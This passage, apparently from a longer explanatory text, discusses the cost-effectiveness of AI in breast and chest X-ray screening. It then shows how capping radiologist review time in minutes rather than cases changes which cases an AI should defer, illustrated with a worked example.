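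AI may be worth having even if it saves no time. Hovda and colleagues suggest that its main benefit in screening may be higher sensitivity, and the economic analysis of the Norwegian programme supports this view. In that analysis, AI was unlikely to be cost-effective at an additional running cost of €3 per examination, even if it replaced one reader for every woman. But if it also reduced interval cancers by 5%, it was cost-effective whatever the health service was willing to pay for better health.

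Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled the British programme and measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. Two human readers plus AI, which saves no human reading, produced the largest health gain. Replacing one reader with AI gained 19 QALYs per 100,000 women invited and saved £31 per woman, while using AI alone gained 9 and saved £160. On these figures, a QALY would have to be worth more than £1 million for replacing one reader to be a better choice than using AI alone.

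*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* makes heavy cuts in reading look less attractive. With one reader plus AI for every woman, the gain was 8.8 QALYs in the modelled population. Leaving low-risk mammograms to the AI and giving the others one reader saved another €20,900 in screening costs, but the gain fell to 5.2 QALYs. That saves about €5,800 for each QALY lost, which most health services would consider too little.

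The case for better detection is strong where a programme has enough radiologists. But AI that finds more cancers without removing any readings does not help a department that has more images than it can read, because the backlog remains and recalls may increase.

### A cap in minutes

A department that is short of time can set its cap in minutes instead of cases. If t(x) is the time that a reviewer is expected to need for case x, N is the number of cases in a day and M is the number of usable reviewer minutes, the limit becomes

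N · E[r(X) · t(X)] ≤ M

The best rule changes too. With a cap on cases, the AI should defer a case when its benefit, g(x), exceeds the price of a review, λ. With a cap on minutes, λ is the price of a minute, and the AI should defer when

g(x) ÷ t(x) > λ

In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, suppose that murky ones take four minutes each, unfamiliar ones still take ten, and subtle ones still take two.

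| Kind of X-ray | Errors avoided per review | Minutes per review | Errors avoided per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.06 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Murky | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the radiologist has 400 minutes and X-rays are ranked by benefit per case, the time goes to 40 unfamiliar X-rays and 6 errors are avoided. If they are ranked by benefit per minute, the same time covers all 200 subtle X-rays and 12 errors are avoided.

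The drawback is that the AI now decides every unfamiliar X-ray, including those of patients with rare implants, because these X-rays take longer to read. If errors on them are more dangerous, the hospital should give those errors more weight when it calculates the benefit. It can also reserve some minutes for slow cases.

The system also has to predict how long each case will take. Computer logs are a reasonable starting point, but they need cleaning, since the recorded times in Norway ranged from zero seconds to 4 hours 47 minutes. Averages for each type of case are safer than individual times, and the hospital should update them when the mix of cases changes.

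Agarwal and colleagues used a similar approach for chest X-rays, weighing the quality of each diagnosis against the cost of radiologists' time. They found that in most cases, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone. Showing radiologists the AI's prediction did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

The time counted for a review should include any work the review causes or prevents. Suppose a screening AI can recall women by itself, and a radiologist can check each recall in one minute. If more than one check in 60 prevents an unnecessary one-hour recall, the checks save more time than they take. A programme short of radiologists should therefore have them make these checks even when its cap is very tight, provided the checks rarely cancel the recall of a woman who has cancer.
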